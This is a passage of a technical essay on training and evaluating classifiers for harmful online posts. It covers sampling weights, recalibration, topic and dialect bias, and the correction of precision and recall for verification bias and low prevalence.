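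The scoring model may also have used information that isn't in the text. "See you at school tomorrow" might be a threat far more often from an account with a history of threats. If such accounts get higher scores, a classifier that uses only text will overestimate the risk when anyone else writes those words. The builder can give the classifier the account history too, or use sampling weights. Markov and colleagues' moderation system has a mild version of this problem, because the team adjusted its selection using metadata as well as scores.

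Bands with very few positives cause a different problem, because the classifier's predictions there depend mostly on patterns learned from other bands. In the bottom band, overestimating the probability by an average of 0.1 percentage points would add 36,000 nonexistent positives to the estimate.

### Do classifiers reproduce the class mix of their training data?

Vidgen and Derczynski warn that classifiers "often predict a similar class distribution" to the one they were trained on. A model trained on a half-abusive dataset might then label about half of new posts abusive. Vidgen and Derczynski offer no experiment to support this, but if generally true, it would be a serious problem, because abusive posts made up 36.7% of the average dataset in their review.

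The warning fits weak classifiers trained on sets balanced by label. If a classifier can't tell the classes apart, its predicted probabilities mostly reflect how common each class was in training. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested this on a biology dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 examples. Balancing the classes left about 50 training examples and raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates, from 0.008 to 0.395. The predictions were far too high, so they must have averaged around 41%, although only 1.4% of the examples were positive.

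Liu attributes most of that error to the tiny training set, because another sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balance.

The more accurate a classifier is, the less its predictions depend on the share of positives in its training set. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives misclassifies 5% of each. At a prevalence of 0.2%, it would flag 5.2% of posts, which is 26 times the true share but far below the 50% in its training set. When training examples are selected by score, the training share may not affect the average prediction at all. A classifier that learned the correct rate for each score band would give an average prediction of 0.2% across the invented corpus, even though 15.1% of its training set was positive.

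### Weighting the training loss

During training, the loss measures how wrong the classifier is on each post. The builder can multiply each loss by the post's sampling weight, from 16 in the top band to 14,400 in the bottom one, so that the weighted training set represents the corpus. On average, this corrects the distortion in the "kill" example and the distortion from selecting posts by account history.

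The drawback is that a few posts dominate the training. Kish's formula for effective sample size gives a rough estimate of the information lost. If there are no positives from the bottom band, the roughly 1,500 positives from the other bands count for about as much as 174 equally weighted ones. Adding a single positive from the bottom band lowers that figure to 33. Capping the weights at 1,440 would bring it back to about 170 but introduce some bias. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a well-chosen cap can make learning more efficient for one family of models.

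Weights may also have little lasting effect on a neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights affected the network early in training, but for most ratios the effect eventually disappeared. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan give a theoretical explanation for why this happens once a network can separate its training examples. Roughly, when every post's loss is close to zero, multiplying it by a large weight changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments, with consistent results.

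Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. But the strength of the penalty then determines how much effect those weights have, and there is no obvious way to choose that strength.

An unweighted loss counts every positive equally, which keeps the variance low. If the model can represent the true relationship between text and harm, no other method can improve on unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case, as Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They argue that large modern models come close to meeting this condition. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias from actively chosen training data can even help large networks trained on few examples.

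King and Zeng generally prefer weighting, but they had in mind the small regression models of social science, which often leave out something important. Their advice suits a classifier based on word counts. For a pre-trained language model, it makes more sense to start without weights and then check the predictions. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that even very flexible models can need weights when they can't represent the true relationship, so the check is still necessary.

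### Recalibrating on a random slice

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's output to match a separate set of labels, without changing the classifier itself. The simplest version adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction. Platt scaling also multiplies the log-odds by a second constant, which can correct a classifier whose predicted probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which is more flexible but needs more positive examples.

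A random slice is the natural choice for correcting the predicted odds, but a slice of 2,000 posts would have only about four positives. Even if the correction is a single constant, the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. With 10,000 random posts and about 20 positives, the factor is still about 1.5. The builder can get more positives by holding back part of the enriched sample from training and using its sampling weights. Large weights do less damage here than in training because the builder is estimating only one or two numbers.

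The recalibration set must contain harmless posts as well as harmful ones. *Baszta* (2026) attributes much of a Polish safety classifier's poor performance on unfamiliar data to miscalibration. Rescaling each category's scores helped, but rescaling fitted to a benchmark with only harmful posts was unusable in practice.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much recalibration can repair. Liu tested it after SMOTE, a method that invents positives by blending real ones. The label-based formula doesn't work there because the invented positives change what the class looks like, and positives written by a language model probably cause the same problem. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of models trained on the original data. But Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which recalibration couldn't fully undo the damage from balancing.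 Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, advise against using Platt scaling automatically after discarding negatives, but find that it may be suitable if it would have worked on a model trained on all the data.

A recent test on hate speech suggests that a change in class mix can account for a small part of a model's calibration error. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled labelled test sets to change how common each class was, and tested models including Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option the user supplies. On the hate speech set HateXplain, Jev's calibration error was 27.9 percentage points before any change in the mix. Under moderate changes, a correction that estimated the new mix from unlabelled posts reduced the error by only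 1.8 points. Recalibrating on labelled posts reduced it far more.

None of these methods can supply information that the classifier lacks. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers of mass-shooting risk on data from a different source and corrected the classifiers using that source's true class proportions. Precision and recall for the highest-risk class stayed at zero in every run. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good recall. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), specialised safety models were better calibrated than general ones, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

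Average precision can't reveal a mistaken correction, because it depends only on the order of the posts. Expected calibration error may not reveal one either when positives are rare. After the mistaken division by 89, this error would be only 0.2 percentage points over the whole invented corpus, because almost every post has a probability near zero. Comparing predictions with labels in each score band is more reliable. If the builder keeps 500 top-band labels out of training, about half will be positive, give or take four percentage points, so an average prediction of 1.1% for those posts would be clearly too low.

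## Topic, author and dialect bias in the trained classifier

Choosing posts with a scoring model doesn't change the chance that a given text is harmful, but it can greatly change the chance that a post containing a particular word is harmful. This happened with "kill", and it can also happen with words unrelated to harm. Suppose 40,000 posts in the invented corpus mention football. The top band holds 500 of them, half of them harmful, and the bottom band holds the other 39,500, all harmless. In the corpus, 0.6% of football posts are harmful. The equal sample would contain about 31 football posts from the top band and 3 from the bottom band, and about 46% of them would be harmful. A classifier trained on this sample may treat "football" as a sign of harm.

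In this example, the scoring model correctly ranked the harmful football posts above the harmless ones. The false cue arises because the sample leaves out nearly all the harmless football posts. Collecting posts by keyword or topic can make this worse.

### Football and sexism

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six public datasets. Three started from roughly random posts and added some that were likely abusive: a set of Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition and the sets by Founta and colleagues and by Razavi and colleagues. The other three, by Warner and Hirschberg, Waseem and Hovy, and Kumar and colleagues, came from searches or pages expected to attract abuse. Wiegand's team trained the same simple classifier on each dataset and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts.

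| Dataset | Selection | Abusive posts | Abusive posts with a listed abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Random, boosted | 9.6% | 77% | 88 | 60–86 |
| Founta | Random, boosted | 14.1% | 76% | 87 | 61–85 |
| Razavi | Random, boosted | 31.9% | 65% | 83 | 60–73 |
| Warner | By topic | 14.3% | 51% | 72 | 49–62 |
| Waseem | By topic | 35.3% | 44% | 81 | 53–62 |
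| Kumar | By topic | 58.1% | 33% | 70 | 56–69 |

Implicit abuse contains no abusive words and relies on things like sarcasm and stereotypes, so it is usually harder for classifiers to detect. F1 should therefore fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as implicit abuse becomes more common. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the exception, with a lot of implicit abuse but a high F1.

Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by how strongly they were associated with abuse. In the Founta set, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words. Waseem and Hovy's searches had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and the top four words in their set were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

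To see what the classifier had learned, the team ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. When the team removed 25 topic words from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and retrained the classifier, F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The full effect is probably larger, because the test posts came from the same dataset and shared any false cues that remained.

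The other topic-based datasets also contained false cues. In Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, "Hollywood" and "CBS" predicted abuse because of antisemitic claims about who controls the media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all posts were abusive. In Kumar's dataset, common Arabic names were associated with abuse.

### Recognising the author

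A few users also wrote most of the racist and sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. In the copy that Wiegand and colleagues examined, one account had written 99% of the racist tweets, more than the 96% given earlier, and two had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) had already warned that such a sample can't represent racism in general, only what a few users wrote.

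*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) measured how much classifiers rely on recognising these tweet authors. It retested two published neural classifiers on the dataset, after correcting mistakes that had inflated the original results. With a random split, F1 for racist and sexist tweets ranged from 61 to 76. When no tweet author appeared in both the training and test sets, F1 for hateful tweets was 24 for one classifier and 7 for the other.

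### Sampling both ways from one source

The six datasets also differ in platform and in their definitions of abuse, which weakens the comparison. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore took both random and keyword samples from each of two sources, the Kaggle set of Wikipedia comments and a larger set of 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. From each source, they took three random samples of 20,000 posts and three samples of posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". From Civil Comments, they also sampled posts that mentioned Trump.

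| Source | Sample | Abusive posts | F1, harmless posts | F1, abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 97.1 | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Many topics | 6.2% | 97.7 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Many topics | 9.3% | 95.6 | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 93.7 | 38.9 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the sampling method makes a difference of about 1% and that the source of the text matters more. The 1% figure is accurate only for harmless posts. For abusive posts, sampling by topic instead of at random lowered F1 by nearly 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. The Wikipedia topic sample had a lower share of abuse, which could explain part of the fall there, but the Civil Comments topic sample contained more abuse than the random one. The paper also reports accuracies of 90.3% and 86.5% for the two Wikipedia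 samples, but these are averages of the precision for each class. The paper's other figures imply accuracies of about 94.7% and 95.5%.

The results support the paper's claim about the source. F1 for abusive posts differs by 32 points between the two random samples, more than twice the largest effect of sampling by topic. Some of that gap may come from how each project labelled its posts.

Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on the claim that choosing posts by topic brings in more implicit abuse. The word list behind the earlier comparison matched 77% of the harmless posts in their random Wikipedia sample, so it did not reliably identify explicit abuse. With a shorter list that three native speakers had checked, 64% of abusive posts in the random sample and 65% in the topic sample contained an abusive word.

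The football result is consistent with this because Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, where relying on a false cue raises the test score.

### Harmless posts about one subject

A dataset's harmless posts can also be too narrow. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) automatically sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics by which words tended to occur together. Eleven topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing, sources and copyright. These topics covered 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

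A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia topics wrongly flagged many ordinary tweets. Its training data contained so many harmless comments about editing that it tended to flag anything else. Removing these topics from the full training set left F1 on Wikipedia unchanged at 0.89. The classifier trained on the remaining data caught 65% of hateful tweets, up from 62%, and correctly passed 97% of ordinary ones, up from 96%. However, it caught 32% of racist tweets, down from 35%.

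The gains are small, but the team found the topics without labels, so a builder could have avoided paying to label more than half the comments. If the builder also wants to measure prevalence, sampling such topics lightly is better than dropping them.

The same experiment shows why a low score on another dataset doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a false cue. Before any topics were removed, the Wikipedia classifier caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive in Founta and colleagues' dataset, but only 26% of the sexist tweets and 35% of the racist ones in Waseem and Hovy's. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute much of that gap to differing definitions, since the Wikipedia labels covered toxic comments in general.

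### Scores that are too high or too low

A scoring model that scores some harmless posts too high does less damage than one that scores harmful posts too low. Suppose a tenth of the posts in the invented corpus are in a dialect that the model scores too high, and that these posts are harmful as often as any others. About 4,000 of the 40,000 posts in the top band should be in this dialect, but the model puts 12,000 there, of which 2,000 are harmful. The 2,500 labels from that band would then include about 750 for dialect posts, 125 of them harmful and 625 harmless.

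The builder pays to label many false alarms, but if the labels are right, training on these posts can correct the bias. Only 17% of the dialect posts in the band are harmful, compared with 64% of the others, so the training data contain plenty of evidence that the dialect isn't a sign of harm. But if labellers wrongly mark 30% of the 625 harmless dialect posts as harmful, they add about 188 false positives to the 125 posts that really are harmful, and the classifier learns the same bias as the scoring model.

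Labellers rarely see harmful posts with low scores. On average, the equal sample includes fewer than one of the 6,000 harmful posts in the bottom band.

Many of those posts are likely to be implicit abuse. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of mostly implicit hate, OpenAI's service missed 33% of the hateful texts and Perspective missed 75%, with the others in between. The services relied heavily on individual words. The words "gay" and "jews" contributed to false alarms on harmless texts, and pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses.

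A service that misses many posts at its usual cut-off may still rank them well enough for sampling. Google's service missed only 36% of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it flagged 39% of the harmless ones. It scored a hateful text above a harmless one only about 65% of the time, compared with about 83% for Perspective, so Perspective would have been better for choosing posts. Drawing from the middle ranks would then give labellers some of the implicit hate, as it did in the Nigerian project, where active learning found many hateful tweets without the original keywords.

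### African American English

The best-studied case of dialect bias involves African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans use in at least some settings. Some of its everyday expressions contain swear words or reclaimed slurs. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave an equivalent AAE sentence containing the word "ass" a score of 95%.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language resembled either African-American English (AAE) or that of white users. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put a larger share of the AAE tweets in a harmful or unwanted category. The classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labeled 18% of the AAE tweets abusive,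 compared with 8% of the others.

Different vocabulary explains only part of this. Among tweets containing the same common sexist insult, that classifier called 7.4% of AAE tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the others. The gaps were usually smaller when the tweets shared a keyword, and a few reversed. The team had no labels for these tweets, so they couldn't rule out a real difference in how often the two groups were abusive.

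In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier trained on a dataset collected with a hate-speech lexicon. Among tweets that labellers had considered inoffensive, it marked 46% of those in African American English (AAE) as offensive, but only 9% of those in white-aligned English. A second classifier, trained on Founta and colleagues' data, wrongly marked 26% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

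These error rates don't show whether the bias came from choosing the tweets or from labelling them. Davidson and colleagues point to selection as one cause. The lexicon contained thousands of terms, but some that are common in AAE appeared on Twitter more often than the rest, so the search collected too many AAE tweets. Topic may also contribute. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found two topics that were especially common among abusive tweets in Founta and colleagues' data, one of them strongly associated with AAE.

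Sap and colleagues isolated the effect of labelling by giving the same tweets to different groups of labellers. They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. Labellers with no information about dialect said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when labellers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. However, some labellers may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

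In the research on annotators' attitudes mentioned earlier, labellers who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were also more likely to rate AAE as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

A builder can check the scoring model and the labels for bias separately. If a dialect makes up 10% of the corpus but 30% of the top band, the model is scoring its posts too high, unless harm really is more common in that dialect. To check the labels, the builder can ask people who know the dialect to relabel a few hundred of those posts without seeing the original labels.

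Recent studies suggest that dialect bias persists in newer systems, but most of the evidence is indirect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a small, older type of classifier, gave text in African American English (AAE) toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for standard English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. The models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on AAE text, and they often gave higher scores to the standard English version of a text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from language models' training data.

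These findings don't show how a current language model would behave if a builder asked it to pick out likely threats. The builder can test this with little effort by scoring pairs of harmless sentences with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and comparing their ranks.

### Finding the false cues

Most remedies require knowing which words the classifier relies on too much. To find candidates, the builder can repeat the ranking that exposed "football", dividing the abuse rate among posts containing each word by the abuse rate among all posts. For "Jew" in Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, that is about 80% divided by 14.3%, or about 5.6. Someone then reads the highest-ranked words and marks those that shouldn't count as evidence of abuse. The ranking should exclude words below a minimum count, since a word that appears only once, in an abusive post, gets the highest possible ratio.

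Markov and colleagues instead examined the trained model. They deleted parts of training examples until the model's score dropped below 0.8, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They estimate that about 97% of the key fragments identified this way were unsafe. They also found that the model could classify the phrase "all immigrants" by itself as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The model also gave high hate scores to text with a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

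### Adding harmless posts and capping authors

Once the builder has a list of suspect words, the most direct remedy is to label random posts that contain them. In the football example, adding 200 random football posts would cut the harmful share of the sample's football posts from 46% to about 7%. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this remedy but didn't test it, and they warn that correcting four football words wouldn't remove every false cue from Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

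Adding 200 posts for each of 25 words would take 5,000 labels, half the budget in the invented example. Tonneau and colleagues' 50 tweets per community is a more manageable number, and a language model could label more if it doesn't have the same bias. The builder should record the extra draw because it raises those posts' inclusion probabilities.

Arango and colleagues limited each user in Waseem and Hovy's dataset to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset, with the same limit. They then tested both classifiers on a third dataset, in which 42% of the tweets were hateful.

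| Classifier | Training data | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged | F1, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original | 12.5% | 4.1% | 21 |
| First | Capped and extended | 64.4% | 57.6% | 53 |
| Second | Original | 13.2% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Second | Capped and extended | 87.3% | 67.5% | 62 |

Flagging every tweet in this test would give an F1 of 59, so the rise in F1 is less impressive than it looks. Most of the gain came from flagging far more tweets, including harmless ones. The new training set also had a higher share of hateful tweets (42% instead of 32%), and the added tweets could have helped without any cap. A cap is still sensible when one person wrote nearly all the examples of a category, but this experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

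### Using several scoring models

Pooling several scoring models, as Rahman and colleagues did, helps most when the models miss different posts. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service missed 33% of hateful texts and Amazon's missed 52%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 17% of hateful texts. If Amazon's service missed every text that OpenAI's did, pooling them would still miss 33%.

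Hartmann and colleagues didn't test combinations of services, but their audit suggests that the services miss some of the same kinds of hate. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the sampled misses at each service. A sixth model of the same type may therefore help less than posts from another source, such as user reports or a language model instructed to look for coded hate.

### Contrasting examples

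Markov and colleagues tried to use synthetic examples to stop their model from associating group names with hate. An early version had confidently classified "black women" as hateful. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. They wanted the model to learn that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself.

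Adding 69,000 such examples to about 90,000 public ones raised average precision for hate on OpenAI's traffic from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision also rose for most other categories, but fell for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled prompts from real traffic then raised average precision for hate to 0.843, a much larger gain from slightly fewer examples.

The gain from the synthetic examples covers all kinds of post, so it doesn't show how much the bias against group names fell. The template could strengthen that bias if the builder used only the two kinds of sentence described above, because a word like "Latino" would then appear only in hateful examples. Adding neutral and friendly sentences about the same groups would prevent this. Markov and colleagues report that their synthetic data reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The word "gay" could still raise the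 model's hate score, and "her" could still raise its sexual content score.

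## Testing a classifier at the real rate of harm

Suppose the builder's finished classifier flags the top 1% of the invented corpus and, for simplicity, ranks posts exactly as the scoring model did. According to the band table, it flags 400,000 posts, of which 56,000 are harmful, so its precision is 14%. The corpus contains 80,000 harmful posts, so its recall is 70%.

The builder doesn't know these figures and has to estimate them from the equal sample of 10,000 labels. Half of the labels come from the top two bands, where the classifier flags every post, and 1,500 of these 5,000 posts are harmful. Only about 13 of the other 5,000 are harmful. If the builder simply counts posts in the sample, precision appears to be 1,500/5,000, or 30%, and recall 1,500/1,513, or 99%.

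| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 14% | 70% |
| Equal sample, no weights | 30% | 99% |
| Equal sample, weighted, with the expected counts | 14% | 70% |
| Weighted, with no labels below the top 10% | 14% | 76% |

Precision comes out too high because the sample takes as many posts from the top band as from the next one, which is nine times larger and has far fewer positives. Recall comes out too high because labellers read one post in 16 at the top of the ranking and one in 14,400 at the bottom, so they see almost none of the posts the classifier missed.

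### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually reserve the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients with an abnormal screening result, so they learn little about disease among the other patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the abnormal results overstates sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and understates specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

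*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients, so those 5 cancers represent about 50. Each biopsy after an abnormal scan represents 1.33 patients, so the 50 cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

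The equal sample also understates specificity. The classifier correctly labels 99% of the harmless posts in the corpus but only 59% of those in the sample, because many of the sample's harmless posts look harmful.

### Weighted precision and recall

The correction uses the same sampling weights as the prevalence estimate. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of labelled post *i*, let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 otherwise, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise:

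precision = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

recall = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

In the equal sample, the flagged positives add up to 1,250 × 16 plus 250 × 144, or 56,000. All the flagged posts add up to 400,000, so precision is 56,000/400,000, or 14%. The positives in the lower two bands add another 24,000 on average, so recall is 56,000/80,000, or 70%.

Medical researchers call this the Begg and Greenes correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it as using the disease rate among verified patients to estimate the number of cases among unverified ones. The correction is sound only if nothing except the test result influenced who was verified. Drawing posts at random within each score band meets this condition. Adding posts that users reported violates it, because a reported post is more likely to be harmful than an unreported one with the same score.

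As with the Claude screener, weights can't correct for leaving out posts that had no chance of selection. If the builder labels only posts in the top 10%, the calculation omits the 6,000 positives in the bottom 90%, and recall comes out as 56,000/74,000, or 76%.

Precision is easier to estimate because it depends only on flagged posts. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for chatbot behaviour that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions. On conversations from the companion app Replika, they checked a stratified sample of 100 flags and weighted the results. Their best system had a precision of about 76%, and a simple linear model had about 38%. They say they can't estimate recall or prevalence on their outside datasets because they labelled flagged responses rather than a representative sample of all responses.

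Testing a classifier that ranks posts differently from the scoring model requires extra labels. Suppose the classifier flags 36,000 posts in the bottom band. The equal sample would include only two or three of them, each with a weight of 14,400, so the precision estimate would depend on those few labels. Running the classifier takes little compute, so the builder can apply it to the whole corpus and draw a new sample from the posts it flags.

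### How a few missed posts change recall

With 2,500 labels per band, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for precision and 9 for recall. As with prevalence, most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the bottom band. If the other bands turn out as expected, the recall estimate is 76% with no positives in the bottom band's sample, 63% with one and 54% with two.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, changing the number of cancers found after normal scans from two to one raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also simulated screening 5,000 people and verifying 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. The test had a true AUC of 0.75, meaning a 75% chance of ranking a sick person above a healthy one. The corrected estimates averaged close to the true value, but the middle 95% ranged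 from 0.58 to 0.86. Confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 77% of the time.

A weighted recall figure should appear with the number of missed positives found in the sample. From "Recall 76%, with no positives found among 2,500 low-scoring posts", a reader can see that the figure could easily be too high.

### The Nigerian Twitter tests

In the Nigerian project, Tonneau and colleagues tested the same classifiers on three sets of tweets. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest.

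- The held-out set was a tenth of the tweets that they had gathered for training with keywords and active learning.
- For the top-scored set, ten models each scored 100 million new tweets, and annotators labelled 200 high-scoring tweets from each model. Half of the 1,965 usable tweets were hateful.
- The random set had 29,999 tweets, of which 49 were hateful.

| Model | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
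|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 models trained on the project's labels | 74% | 82% | 21% |
| BERTweet, the best of these on random tweets | 84% | 89% | 34% |
| Perspective | – | 60% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, with no training examples | – | 60% | 3% |
| A model trained on HateXplain, a US dataset | 84% (on HateXplain) | 52% | 0.6% |

A held-out score can be misleading. The HateXplain model matched the best Nigerian models on its own test set but was almost useless on random Nigerian tweets. For example, it mistakenly gave high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because the greeting contains a word that is a slur in the United States.

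The results on random tweets are imprecise because only 49 of those tweets were hateful. The team's best classifier would catch about 60% of hateful tweets if moderators reviewed the top 1% of the ranking. If that means 29 of 49, the true recall could be between about 45% and 72%.

### HateDay

In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available models from 2024 and earlier on the 240,000 random tweets in their twelve samples, on academic hate-speech datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to probe known weaknesses in such models. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. No model reached 50% for both precision and recall in any language or country.

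The number of hateful tweets in the samples ranged from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, so some results are much more reliable than others. Differences in prevalence also make countries harder to compare. Perspective's average precision was 43% in India and 9% in Kenya, but hateful tweets were about eight times as common in India, which would raise average precision there even if the model ranked tweets equally well in both countries.

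### What lower prevalence explains

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common harmful posts are, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, but precision does. If a classifier has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, and prevalence is θ, then:

precision = *r*θ / (*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ))

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this relationship to predict the whole curve at a new prevalence. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% when half the posts are harmful. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the same classifier has a precision of 1.4%.

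The formula can predict precision accurately. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector had a precision of 91% to 100% on two pools of data where at least 82% of items were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%.

The average precision of a random ranking is roughly equal to the prevalence, so the same score means different things at different prevalences. For the Nigerian classifiers, 82% on the top-scored set is less than twice the chance level, while 21% on the random set is about 130 times chance. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on prevalence because it is calculated only from recall and false positive rates. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated scores, where the ROC curves at 50% and 1% prevalence coincide but average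 precision changes.

We can use the formula to estimate how far the Nigerian result should have fallen from prevalence alone. If the scores of hateful and harmless tweets follow two bell curves of equal width, an average precision of 82% in a half-hateful set falls to about 1.5% at a prevalence of 0.16%. The classifiers actually averaged 21%. For Perspective in English, about 31% of posts in academic datasets are hateful, compared with only 0.4% of random tweets. By the same rough calculation, its average precision should have fallen from 59% to about 2%, but the measured figure was 10%.

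Lower prevalence is therefore more than enough to explain both falls. Differences in content must have made the random tweets easier to rank overall, probably because the harmless tweets in the selected sets were harder to recognise. For every hateful tweet, the top-scored set had 0.4 offensive and 0.6 neutral tweets, while the random set had about 10 offensive and 600 neutral ones, and most neutral tweets are easy to recognise. The bell curves are only an assumption, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

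### What harder content explains

Some hateful tweets in the random samples were still very hard to find. Low prevalence can't be the cause, because prevalence doesn't affect recall at a given false positive rate. On Nigerian tweets, reviewing the top 10% of the ranking raised recall only to 76%. The remaining hateful tweets ranked lower, among tweets that were nearly all harmless. In HateDay, reviewing the top 10% caught 70% to 90% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish.

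Tonneau and colleagues found that hate against political groups was over-represented among the hateful tweets outside HateDay's top 1% in ten of the twelve samples. Annotators had also disagreed more often about these missed tweets than about hateful tweets in general, so some are borderline cases that no classifier could settle. Models did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76 across the samples), but more labelled data showed no significant benefit. This suggests labelling a wider range of targets before labelling more posts, though the evidence comes from only twelve samples.

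The main problem at the top of the ranking was offensive tweets that attacked no protected group, which made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other high-scoring tweets quoted someone else's hate speech or were replies whose meaning depended on a missing conversation.

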